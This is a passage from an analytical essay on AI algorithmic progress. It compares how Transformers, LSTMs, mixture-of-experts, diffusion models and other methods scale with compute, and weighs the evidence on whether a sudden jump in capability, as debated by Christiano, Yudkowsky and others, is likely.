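These values are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded coefficients give a gain of 6.8 instead of 7.9. The total of 3,360 for 2023 is counted the same way as the last column, though the team assembled it from separate steps. Measuring how much less compute a Transformer would have needed to match the best possible LSTM of 2023 would give a number about ten times smaller.

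Christiano's threefold estimate fits this function only at about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute in either 2017 translation model. The estimate was much too low for plain LSTMs at the scales people cared about in 2021.

The gain is 1 when C^0.28 equals 4,175, so the crossover is at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP. At 40 tokens per parameter, that budget trains a model with about 190,000 parameters. The vocabulary in these experiments has 50,257 tokens, so such a model would have fewer than four numbers to represent each token. The crossover therefore has little practical meaning for text. The Transformer was already ahead at the scale of the smallest useful models. A researcher who compared the two networks in a small experiment would have picked the right one, but would not have seen how much its lead grows with compute.

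### How far the curves can be trusted

By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter and token, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP. At that budget, the fitted gain is about 14. A gain of 29 requires an LSTM with roughly 10^18 FLOP, ten times more than any the team trained. To match the Transformers of 2023, an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, so the estimated gain of 3,360 assumes that the LSTM's curve stays straight for another eight orders of magnitude. If LSTMs scale poorly beyond 100 million parameters, as Gwern believed, the true gain is larger. The experiments can't test this, because their largest LSTM had only a fifth as many parameters.

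The part of each LSTM that reads the text is also small, because most of the parameters are in the table that converts tokens into vectors. The largest LSTM has a state of 384 numbers, and its table, which has a vector of that size for each of 50,257 tokens, takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. That leaves only about 1.2 million for reading the text. In the largest Transformer, about 16 million of 29 million parameters are outside the table. Kaplan and colleagues left such tables out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the trends. The table's share shrinks as an LSTM grows, so it is hard to know whether a slope measured when the table contains most of the parameters would hold for a network thousands of times larger.

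The comparison also depends on a single LSTM setup. Gundlach and colleagues based it on the strongest published settings from before the Transformer and tested some of its choices. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every scale. Leaving out dropout, a common technique against overfitting, improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the training signal reached back through only 32 tokens at a time, and they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Their exponent for the Transformer agrees with other measurements on similar data, which range from 0.092 to 0.106, but the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 has no similar check. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling.

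The short sequences probably have the opposite effect. Kaplan and colleagues found the Transformer's advantage in the later part of a 1,024-token context, but these experiments stop at 128 tokens, so the measured gain may be too low for long texts. The 128-token limit also means that memory over hundreds of words can't explain the difference in slope here.

Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over such a long extrapolation. The LSTM's and Transformer's exponents differ by only about 0.026. When the team made that gap 25% smaller or larger and left the coefficients alone, the total for 2023 ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That test is too harsh, because it pivots the line at 1 FLOP and changes the predicted losses at budgets where the team had measured them. Pivoting the line at 10^16 FLOP, inside the measured range, is fairer and gives totals from 485 to 35,860, which still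 differ by a factor of 74. The choice of irreducible loss matters much less.

We can be much more confident that the gain grows with scale than in any figure for 2023. The fitted exponents differ by 0.026, and their confidence intervals are at most ±0.001. If the true slopes were equal, only a systematic tuning mistake that hurt large LSTMs more than small ones could explain the difference. The speech experiments also found a steeper curve for the Transformer, using different data and a different measure of error.

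### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference

As with the mixture-of-experts series measured against LSTMs, growth in compute can look like better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, gives an example. Suppose Transformers replace LSTMs in 2018, and developers then make them larger every year until 2025 but change nothing else. If the advantage over an LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, anyone who uses the LSTM as the reference will record a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, or 39% a year, while anyone who uses the 2018 Transformer will record none.

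An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses what it calls an extreme case to show how growth in compute can be mistaken for better algorithms. Researchers usually assume that capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, so they estimate A by dividing capability by compute. But suppose that capability is really min(A, T)·T, so that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. If A is 1,000 and compute grows from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Dividing by compute gives 10 at first and 100 later, an apparent tenfold improvement in algorithms, although A never changed. The appendix also says that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong, but that is a strong claim to base on experiments with such small models.

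The effect on Ho and colleagues' estimate of eight months is less clear. A commenter on the February essay pointed out that their data include many Transformers of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle find no progress. That would be true if the formula had a separate slope for each architecture. But it has one slope for both, so the fitted line is probably too shallow for Transformers. Since the large Transformers are also the recent ones, the formula can count their extra gains from scale as progress over time. The commenter also acknowledged that the results are very noisy because compute and date rise together so closely in the data. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, discussed the new experiments in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. According to the February essay, he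 had some criticisms but accepted the main point about scale.

Parker Whitfill raised a separate objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, which can bias the fit in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms allow developers to use less data, it overestimates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

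Whitfill's evidence on which is the case is the exponent for data, which is about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit but about 0.37 in controlled experiments. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the full ninefold correction can't be right. Compounded over the same period, the lower rate would turn 22,000 into its ninth root, about 3, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain than that even in their small models. Their experiments avoid the problem because they chose the algorithm and the compute independently. But they used the 22,000 as the total to be explained, so if that number is unreliable, coming close to it is weak support for their extrapolation.

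The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every three weeks for 88%. For language models released between 2023 and 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times, against about 3 times in Ho and colleagues' data. It uses scores on capability tests instead of loss, and counts improvements made after the main training run. Neither result shows whether gains depend on compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, couldn't examine that either, because it had too few starting models across different orders of magnitude of compute.

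To judge whether the Transformer made progress jump, we should compare it with the best method researchers were using just before it appeared. Even compared with a plain LSTM, the jump was moderate. The gain was 77-fold at compute budgets near those of 2017, which equals about three years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year. That is well below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts considers rare.

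But by 2016 attention was already a popular addition to LSTMs, as Christiano had argued, and the best systems used it. On English-to-French translation, the larger Transformer used about a fifth of the compute of the best single model of its time. Ho and colleagues cite another team's calculation that the Transformer achieved a 61-fold gain over a 2014 network on the same task. Gundlach and colleagues used an LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and did not train one with attention. Their curves therefore measure the whole improvement from 2012 to the Transformer, including gains that researchers had already made before it appeared.

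## Which other methods lose at small scale and win at large scale?

Several other methods have an advantage that grows with compute, but few closely follow the Transformer's pattern of losing at small scale and winning at large scale. Mixture-of-experts and a better split of compute between model size and data help more as scale increases, but they were never worse at small scale. Diffusion language models overtake standard ones in some experiments, but mainly because the standard models were trained with a bad setting. Some improvements help small models more than large ones.

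### Image Transformers

A convolutional network, the standard tool for image recognition in the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A Vision Transformer cuts the picture into square patches and treats them like words, so it has to learn most of these patterns from examples. The built-in assumptions help most when examples are scarce.

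*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared Vision Transformers with convolutional networks on datasets of different sizes. The convolutional networks were more accurate when both were trained on 1.3 million images. With 300 million images, the Vision Transformers overtook them and needed two to four times less compute to reach the same accuracy. The ranking here depends mainly on the amount of data.

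Later work narrowed the gap at both small and large scale. Stronger data augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, made Vision Transformers competitive on 1.3 million images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and got roughly the same accuracy as Vision Transformers trained with similar compute. Vision Transformers did overtake convolutional networks at large scale with the training recipes of 2020, but the gain was small, and better training of convolutional networks removed most of it.

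### Model size against data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it.

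Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the earlier advice would cost. They assumed that the DeepMind team's formula for the loss is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan's advice amounts to N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27. Putting these into the formula gives the loss that a developer would get by following it. Dividing C by the compute that the best split needs for the same loss gives the gain:

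M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The bracket is the reducible loss under Kaplan's advice. Its first term comes from limited model size and its second from limited data. The advice adds so little data as the budget grows that the second term shrinks very slowly and makes up nearly all of the reducible loss at high budgets.

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's split | Chinchilla split | Gain |
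|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 120 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46 |

The two recipes nearly coincide around 10^19 FLOP and diverge at larger budgets. They never cross, because the calculation assumes that the Chinchilla split is best at every budget. But a developer who compared them at 10^19 FLOP would have found no meaningful difference.

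Probably nobody ever incurred the 46-fold penalty. The correction came after about two years, and Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know which recipe many developers were following. The case still shows how an error in a scaling rule can let a large unused gain accumulate.

### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary "dense" Transformer, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, with many separate networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can have many more parameters without much more computation per token.

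Estimates of the saving vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain, their upper estimate from several earlier comparisons. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and estimated a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, rising with compute as a power law. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25 FLOP.

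Part of the difference comes from how the experts are designed. Krajewski and colleagues split each expert into smaller ones and let the router choose more of them, which allows more combinations without activating more parameters. Their estimate uses the best expert size at each budget, while older models usually made each expert as large as the layer it replaced. The estimate at 10^25 FLOP is also a long extrapolation, because their models had at most 3.7 billion total parameters and trained on at most 130 billion tokens.

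Tian and colleagues tested their formula on a larger model that had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion of them for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it had a slightly lower loss than a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, using about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, but one pair of models isn't enough to confirm how the gain grows as models get larger.

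Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite in 2022, that dense models catch up as they get larger. Krajewski and colleagues traced this to the study's fixed dataset of 130 billion tokens. Larger models need more text, and in Krajewski's fits, mixture-of-experts models benefit more from longer training than dense models do. Holding the data constant therefore made the mixture-of-experts advantage appear to shrink with model size, although it grew when the data was scaled up too.

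Even the most generous estimate grows only from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude, or about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also derives conditions under which extra experts mainly change the height of the scaling curve and not its exponent. Krajewski and colleagues conclude that well-designed mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones at any budget, so researchers could have identified the better method with a small experiment. The FLOP count doesn't include memory, though, and the hardware has to hold all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

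### Diffusion models and scarce data

A standard language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model is trained on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts those from the context on both sides. To generate text, it starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. Learning to predict in any order is harder than in a single order, so these models need more compute to reach the same loss.

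A widely cited study estimated that diffusion language models need 16 times as much pretraining compute as autoregressive ones to perform equally well. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models and found that part of this gap comes from the older scoring method, which tests a model on random token orders it would never use in practice. Exact scoring of the same trained models reduced the gap from 17.8-fold to 12.8-fold. Newer designs that produce text in short blocks, from left to right, reduced it to between 3.0-fold and 7.8-fold.

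These experiments used only fresh text, and they don't suggest that diffusion will win at a realistic scale. The fitted exponents are 0.0659 for the full-sequence diffusion model and 0.0618 for the standard one. Taken literally, those curves would meet only beyond 10^35 FLOP.

Diffusion models can overtake standard models when training repeats the same text many times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best standard model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training made standard models worse as they memorised the text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so each repetition is a slightly different exercise.

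From these runs the team derived a formula for the critical compute budget, at which the two methods tie:

C = 192 · U^2.174

U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens the formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and each doubling of the data raises it about 4.5-fold. At 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest runs today, diffusion would win only if the developer had fewer than about 80 billion unique tokens. With 10 trillion tokens the critical budget would be 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over that text takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would have to use roughly 100,000 times as much compute on the same data before diffusion caught up. The 10-trillion-token estimate extends the formula to a dataset 100,000 times larger than any used to fit it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also finds that the crossover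 comes later as unique data increases. With more than 1.5 billion unique tokens, the crossover did not appear within runs of 96 billion tokens.

A later experiment undermined much of the result. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, noticed that the earlier comparisons had used the same weak weight decay for both methods. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. They repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters:

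| Training recipe | Loss, standard model | Loss, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak weight decay | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the second row is best read as a tie. The two methods were also comparable at 140 and 664 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had already credited most of diffusion's data efficiency to randomly hiding tokens, and matched it in standard models with dropout and weight decay. Xu and colleagues found a small further benefit from hiding some input tokens in a standard model, lowering their largest model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317.

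Christiano's condition requires an old method that stops improving. Standard models did stop improving here, and even got worse, but developers could fix the problem by changing one setting, without a new kind of model. Before treating a stall as a limit of the method, we should check how hard anyone has tried to tune it at that scale.

### Improvements that fade or reverse

Developers usually filter web text before training, discarding spam, repetition and badly written pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that this helps small runs and hurts sufficiently large ones. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. With enough training, models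 with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text.

Filtering keeps a small model from using its limited capacity on low-quality text. A larger model can learn the good and bad text separately, and the bad text still contains some information. Mohri and colleagues even added documents with their words in random order and found that sufficiently large models improved with enough training. They don't expect this to hold for text that is fluent but false, because a model can't identify it as text to ignore.

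The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises quickly as the collection grows. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat text from a common filter called RefinedWeb. It needed three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, the team projects a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, whether they assume four passes over the data or 600 tokens per parameter. But four passes at that budget would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters, and the largest collection in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the archive.

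Optimizers, the rules that convert a model's errors into parameter changes, can also lose their advantage as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested newer designs against AdamW, the usual choice. The best sped up training 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters but only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Gundlach and colleagues, however, found almost the same scaling exponent for Adam and plain gradient descent, so not every optimizer behaves this way. A researcher who assumed that small-scale gains carry over would overestimate newer optimizers and filtering, and underestimate the Transformer.

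### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Forethought thinks this was probably the largest single jump in AI performance in recent years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models match the performance of models with ten times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models also need much more compute to answer a question.

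The gain from reinforcement learning likely depends on scale, because training can reinforce only the successes that occur. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.06% chance of containing a success. If a larger model solves it once in 20, the chance is 96%. The same training could therefore be useless for the small model and effective for the larger one. Forethought also cites reports that small models plateau at a much lower level than larger ones.

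Researchers have published curves of compute-equivalent gain against compute for pretraining, but nobody has published one for reinforcement learning. Such a curve would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning follows many choices about data and pretraining that also affect the result. Its main value may also lie in helping models with unfamiliar kinds of problems, and there is no agreed test for that. The gain probably depends on scale, but nobody knows how strongly, or at what scale any crossover would occur.

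### Can small experiments reveal a crossover early?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which give a roughly constant gain, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt at low compute but help a lot at high compute. It puts the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and two changes to attention in the second group. Josephson, a member of the same team, concluded in a commentary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that is right, small experiments will tend to miss the most important improvements.

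The team's own experiments give this little support. They trained models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each and measured these compute-equivalent gains:

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
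| Rotary position encoding (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Three compute-independent changes together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, as the team predicted, but neither beat the baseline. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half. Two model sizes so close together can't establish a trend. The figures are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should be above 1 by the team's definition.

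Multi-query attention is one of Josephson's main examples of an innovation whose value appeared only at scale, but it is a poor example. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and each head stores a key and a value for every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set. This does little for training loss, which is what the experiments measured. It saves memory when a model generates text, and that saving can be calculated without training a large model. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads, 128 numbers per key or value, and two bytes per number stores 2.6 megabytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Sharing one set reduces that to about 4 gigabytes. The benefit was also visible in 2019, when the method's inventor measured a fall in generation time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token.

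Past research also suggests that developers can find major improvements with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading open models. About half each took less total compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a quarter took almost none. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in one of today's largest training runs.

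But that was more than ten times the training compute of a typical notable model in 2017. Barnett's totals also omit failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and secret methods at the leading companies. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models.

Tom Davidson disagreed with Josephson's conclusion. He argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even as runs at the frontier became rarer. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Both points can be right, since much depends on whether researchers test a method at one size or several.

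Testing two methods at several sizes can predict where they will cross. In the invented pair that crosses at 10^20 FLOP, the new method's gain is 0.01 at 10^16 FLOP and 0.1 at 10^18. It loses badly at both sizes, but its gain grows tenfold between them, and extending that line gives the right crossover. If the team misjudges the slope by 20%, the predicted crossover still falls between about 5 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

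The crossover is much harder to predict when the gain changes slowly. Suppose a method has a gain of 0.5 at 10^18 FLOP and improves by only 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. Its crossover is at 10^24 FLOP, but the same 20% error could put the estimate anywhere from 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Small experiments are therefore best at revealing steep improvements, which are also the ones that could produce a large jump.

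Extrapolations from small runs can still mislead if the setup is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues based their advice on model size on such an extrapolation. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the parameters Kaplan's team left out of their counts and partly to their use of the same length of learning-rate warm-up for every model size. Clark and colleagues kept the dataset fixed while their models grew, and the early diffusion comparisons used a weight decay suited to a single pass over the data. All of these mistakes could also have occurred in larger runs with the same settings.

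## Could a large research field miss a big improvement for years?

Physicists discovered superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, in 1911. A 1957 theory explained the effect and seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, a surprising material for the purpose, was a superconductor at around that limit. By 1988 related ceramics had raised the record to about 125 kelvin. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts the discovery of one of these related ceramics among ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once.

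A research field can therefore miss a big improvement for decades. Christiano's condition for a hard takeoff requires AI researchers to miss one while their budgets grow from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable models, that growth will take a little over eight years. The best-known oversights in language modelling did not last as long. About three years passed between the first use of attention in 2014 and the Transformer, and about two between Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size and its correction.

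### Language models without the Transformer

Gwern imagined a world without Transformers, in which OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and sees little improvement. The field goes on using networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, and researchers come to regard language modelling as a mature technology that needs either new ideas or far more compute than anyone will have for decades. Gwern thought anyone could check this against the real world, where no recurrent network that scaled well had appeared by 2021.

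By 2021, though, the people who might have improved recurrent networks had good reason to work on Transformers instead, so their lack of progress doesn't show what they would have achieved otherwise.

Christiano asked which counterfactual Gwern had in mind. In the one closest to actual history, researchers still use attention widely with LSTMs but never try it alone. This scenario is also the least likely to last long, because somebody only has to remove the LSTM and test the result.

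The curves that Gundlach and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how far language modelling would have jumped if the Transformer had been discovered later. At about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the budget of a notable model in 2017, an LSTM needs about 140 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach the same loss, which equals 3.5 years of growth in compute. The factor rises with the 0.39th power of the budget, so each year of delay adds about 0.39 years to the jump. Discovering the Transformer in 2022 would have put language modelling about 5.4 years ahead of the LSTM trend, and discovering it in 2027 would have put it about 7.4 years ahead.

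The jump grows more slowly than the delay because LSTMs would have grown larger and better in the meantime. The figures are as uncertain as the extrapolated curves, and they probably overstate the jump because the LSTM had no attention.

A complete stall would also have slowed the growth of budgets, because companies have little reason to pay for 100,000 times more compute if their methods can't use it. Chips would still have become cheaper, and large computers might have been built for other uses, but the growth that Christiano's condition assumes is less likely in Gwern's scenario.

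### What recurrent networks achieved later

An LSTM has to process its tokens in order because each state depends on the previous one through a nonlinear function. Many newer recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, make the update linear. In the simplest case the new state is a·s + b, where s is the old state and neither a nor b depends on it. Two steps in a row give:

a₂(a₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

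Merging two neighbouring steps gives another step of the same form. A processor can therefore merge all the steps in pairs, repeat this with the results, and process 1,024 tokens in ten rounds.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a recurrent design that also trains in parallel. The xLSTM's developers include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM in the 1990s. The study includes 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget in the study.

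The advantage seems to come mainly from needing less compute to process long texts. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss depended on parameter count in nearly the same way for both designs. But recurrence takes less compute than attention on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a Transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid that uses attention in every fourth layer. The researchers trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, on the same data. The hybrid and the purely recurrent network both had lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute. According to the fitted curves, at one billion parameters the Transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach a given loss, while the purely recurrent network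 needs about 1.2 times as many as the Transformer. When the curves are extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, the Transformer needs 1.9 times as many tokens as the hybrid and 1.7 times as many as the purely recurrent network.

The purely recurrent network's result reverses with scale, but the reversal is small and rests on an extrapolation to models 70 times larger than any in the fit. Even for the hybrid, the predicted advantage at 10^22 FLOP is only 0.042 in loss, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Better evidence comes from a full-scale run, in which Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about six trillion tokens. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the loss of a very similar Transformer.

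Purely recurrent models still have trouble copying or looking up details from a long text, because their state has a fixed size. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found the same problem with retrieval and found that hybrids consistently had lower loss than models using only standard attention. Several companies' recent models are hybrids, including Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H.

Recurrent networks as a family can therefore use large amounts of compute well, which Gwern had doubted. It is much harder to say when anyone would have found the better designs without the Transformer. The xLSTM alternates recurrent layers with Transformer-style feed-forward layers. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers use queries, keys and values, and its developers took most of their settings from a Transformer they had already tuned. Companies had also invested heavily in language models because Transformers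 worked.

But some of the necessary ideas were old. The earliest work Merrill and colleagues cite on training recurrent networks in parallel dates from 2017, the same year as the Transformer. A delay of a few years is easy to imagine, but no experiment now can show whether the delay would have lasted eight years.

### Why big jumps might become rarer

Christiano expected large gains from single innovations to become less common as AI grew. He defined an innovation as an idea that takes little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. He gave AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and the Transformer as examples of big wins by groups that were small relative to their field. He thought the Transformer was the smaller jump and that later ones would be smaller still. So he said in 2021 that within a few years, an innovation worth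 more than a fourfold increase in compute would be very surprising.

The reasoning is partly economic. When a problem is worth little money, a small team can get far ahead, perhaps because nobody has tried the obvious things. Once it is worth billions, many teams work on it, and each builds on what the others have published. Christiano said that a world where teams of 10 to 20 people find hundredfold savings shortly before transformative AI would be very far from the one he expected.

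Shulman made a related argument from the law of large numbers. Suppose every useful idea contributes the same small amount. A field that finds four a year on average will often find only two, or as many as six, so its progress is uneven. A field that averages 400 will usually find between 380 and 420, so its progress looks smooth. Shulman thought past technology, including computer science, fit this picture well enough for the law to be a good first approximation when thousands or millions of people contribute.

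The approximation fails if a few ideas account for most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues, who credit the Transformer with most of the gain by 2023, describe algorithmic progress as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare architectural changes. If they are even roughly right, averaging over thousands of small ideas does little to smooth total progress, which would depend far more on when the next architecture arrives.

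Yudkowsky also doubted that a large field searches widely. He thought there were many more undiscovered ideas like the Transformer, but that employers mostly pay researchers for work with predictable benefits. If thousands of people make small changes to the same design, we can't infer much from the size of the field about how soon somebody will try a very different one.

### Jumps in other technologies

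AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas such as bridges, ships and explosives. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The group had verified only a handful of such jumps when it called them rare. Twelve of the trends (32%) had a jump of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

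Those shares are upper bounds, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere looked at 50 technologies and found a big discontinuity in 12. Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or four of the 50 (8%).

A forecast for AI based on such counts depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts found about one large, clear jump per thousand years of each trend, which implies a 1% chance per decade. But its trends include centuries in which hardly anything happened. Of the new data points, 1.4% were such jumps, so a technology with ten new data points in a decade would have a 13% chance. New records in AI are more frequent than that, so its chance would be higher by this measure. The historical counts show that huge jumps are uncommon, but they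 aren't enough to determine whether the chance for AI is 1% or 20%.

AI has had few large jumps by this measure. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet wasn't a jump of that size either, although only two years of earlier contest results were available for comparison. The closest case in the 2021 debate is DeepMind's Go program, whose lead Christiano estimated at about ten years.

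Yudkowsky and Bensinger thought such statistics had little bearing on the question. Yudkowsky's example was the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines of its kind had not. Nobody could have predicted this by studying trends in travel, and the aeroplane didn't need an unprecedented material. Bensinger added that how much a technology can do depends on its physical properties. On that view, the history of bridges should count for very little compared with direct evidence about intelligence, such as the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

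Cotra answered that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel. Christiano thinks the measures that improve smoothly are the ones many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was competing to increase the height of powered flights in 1903.

Grace's figures support part of each side's argument. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, with a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest liner, and AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further before then, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles.

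Someone could have predicted that jump by following the range and speed of aircraft, but not by following the transatlantic record alone. The technology was already publicly known, since the first flight came 16 years before the jump. An AI method that improves steadily on small problems could likewise cause a sudden change in performance on a task it previously couldn't do at all.

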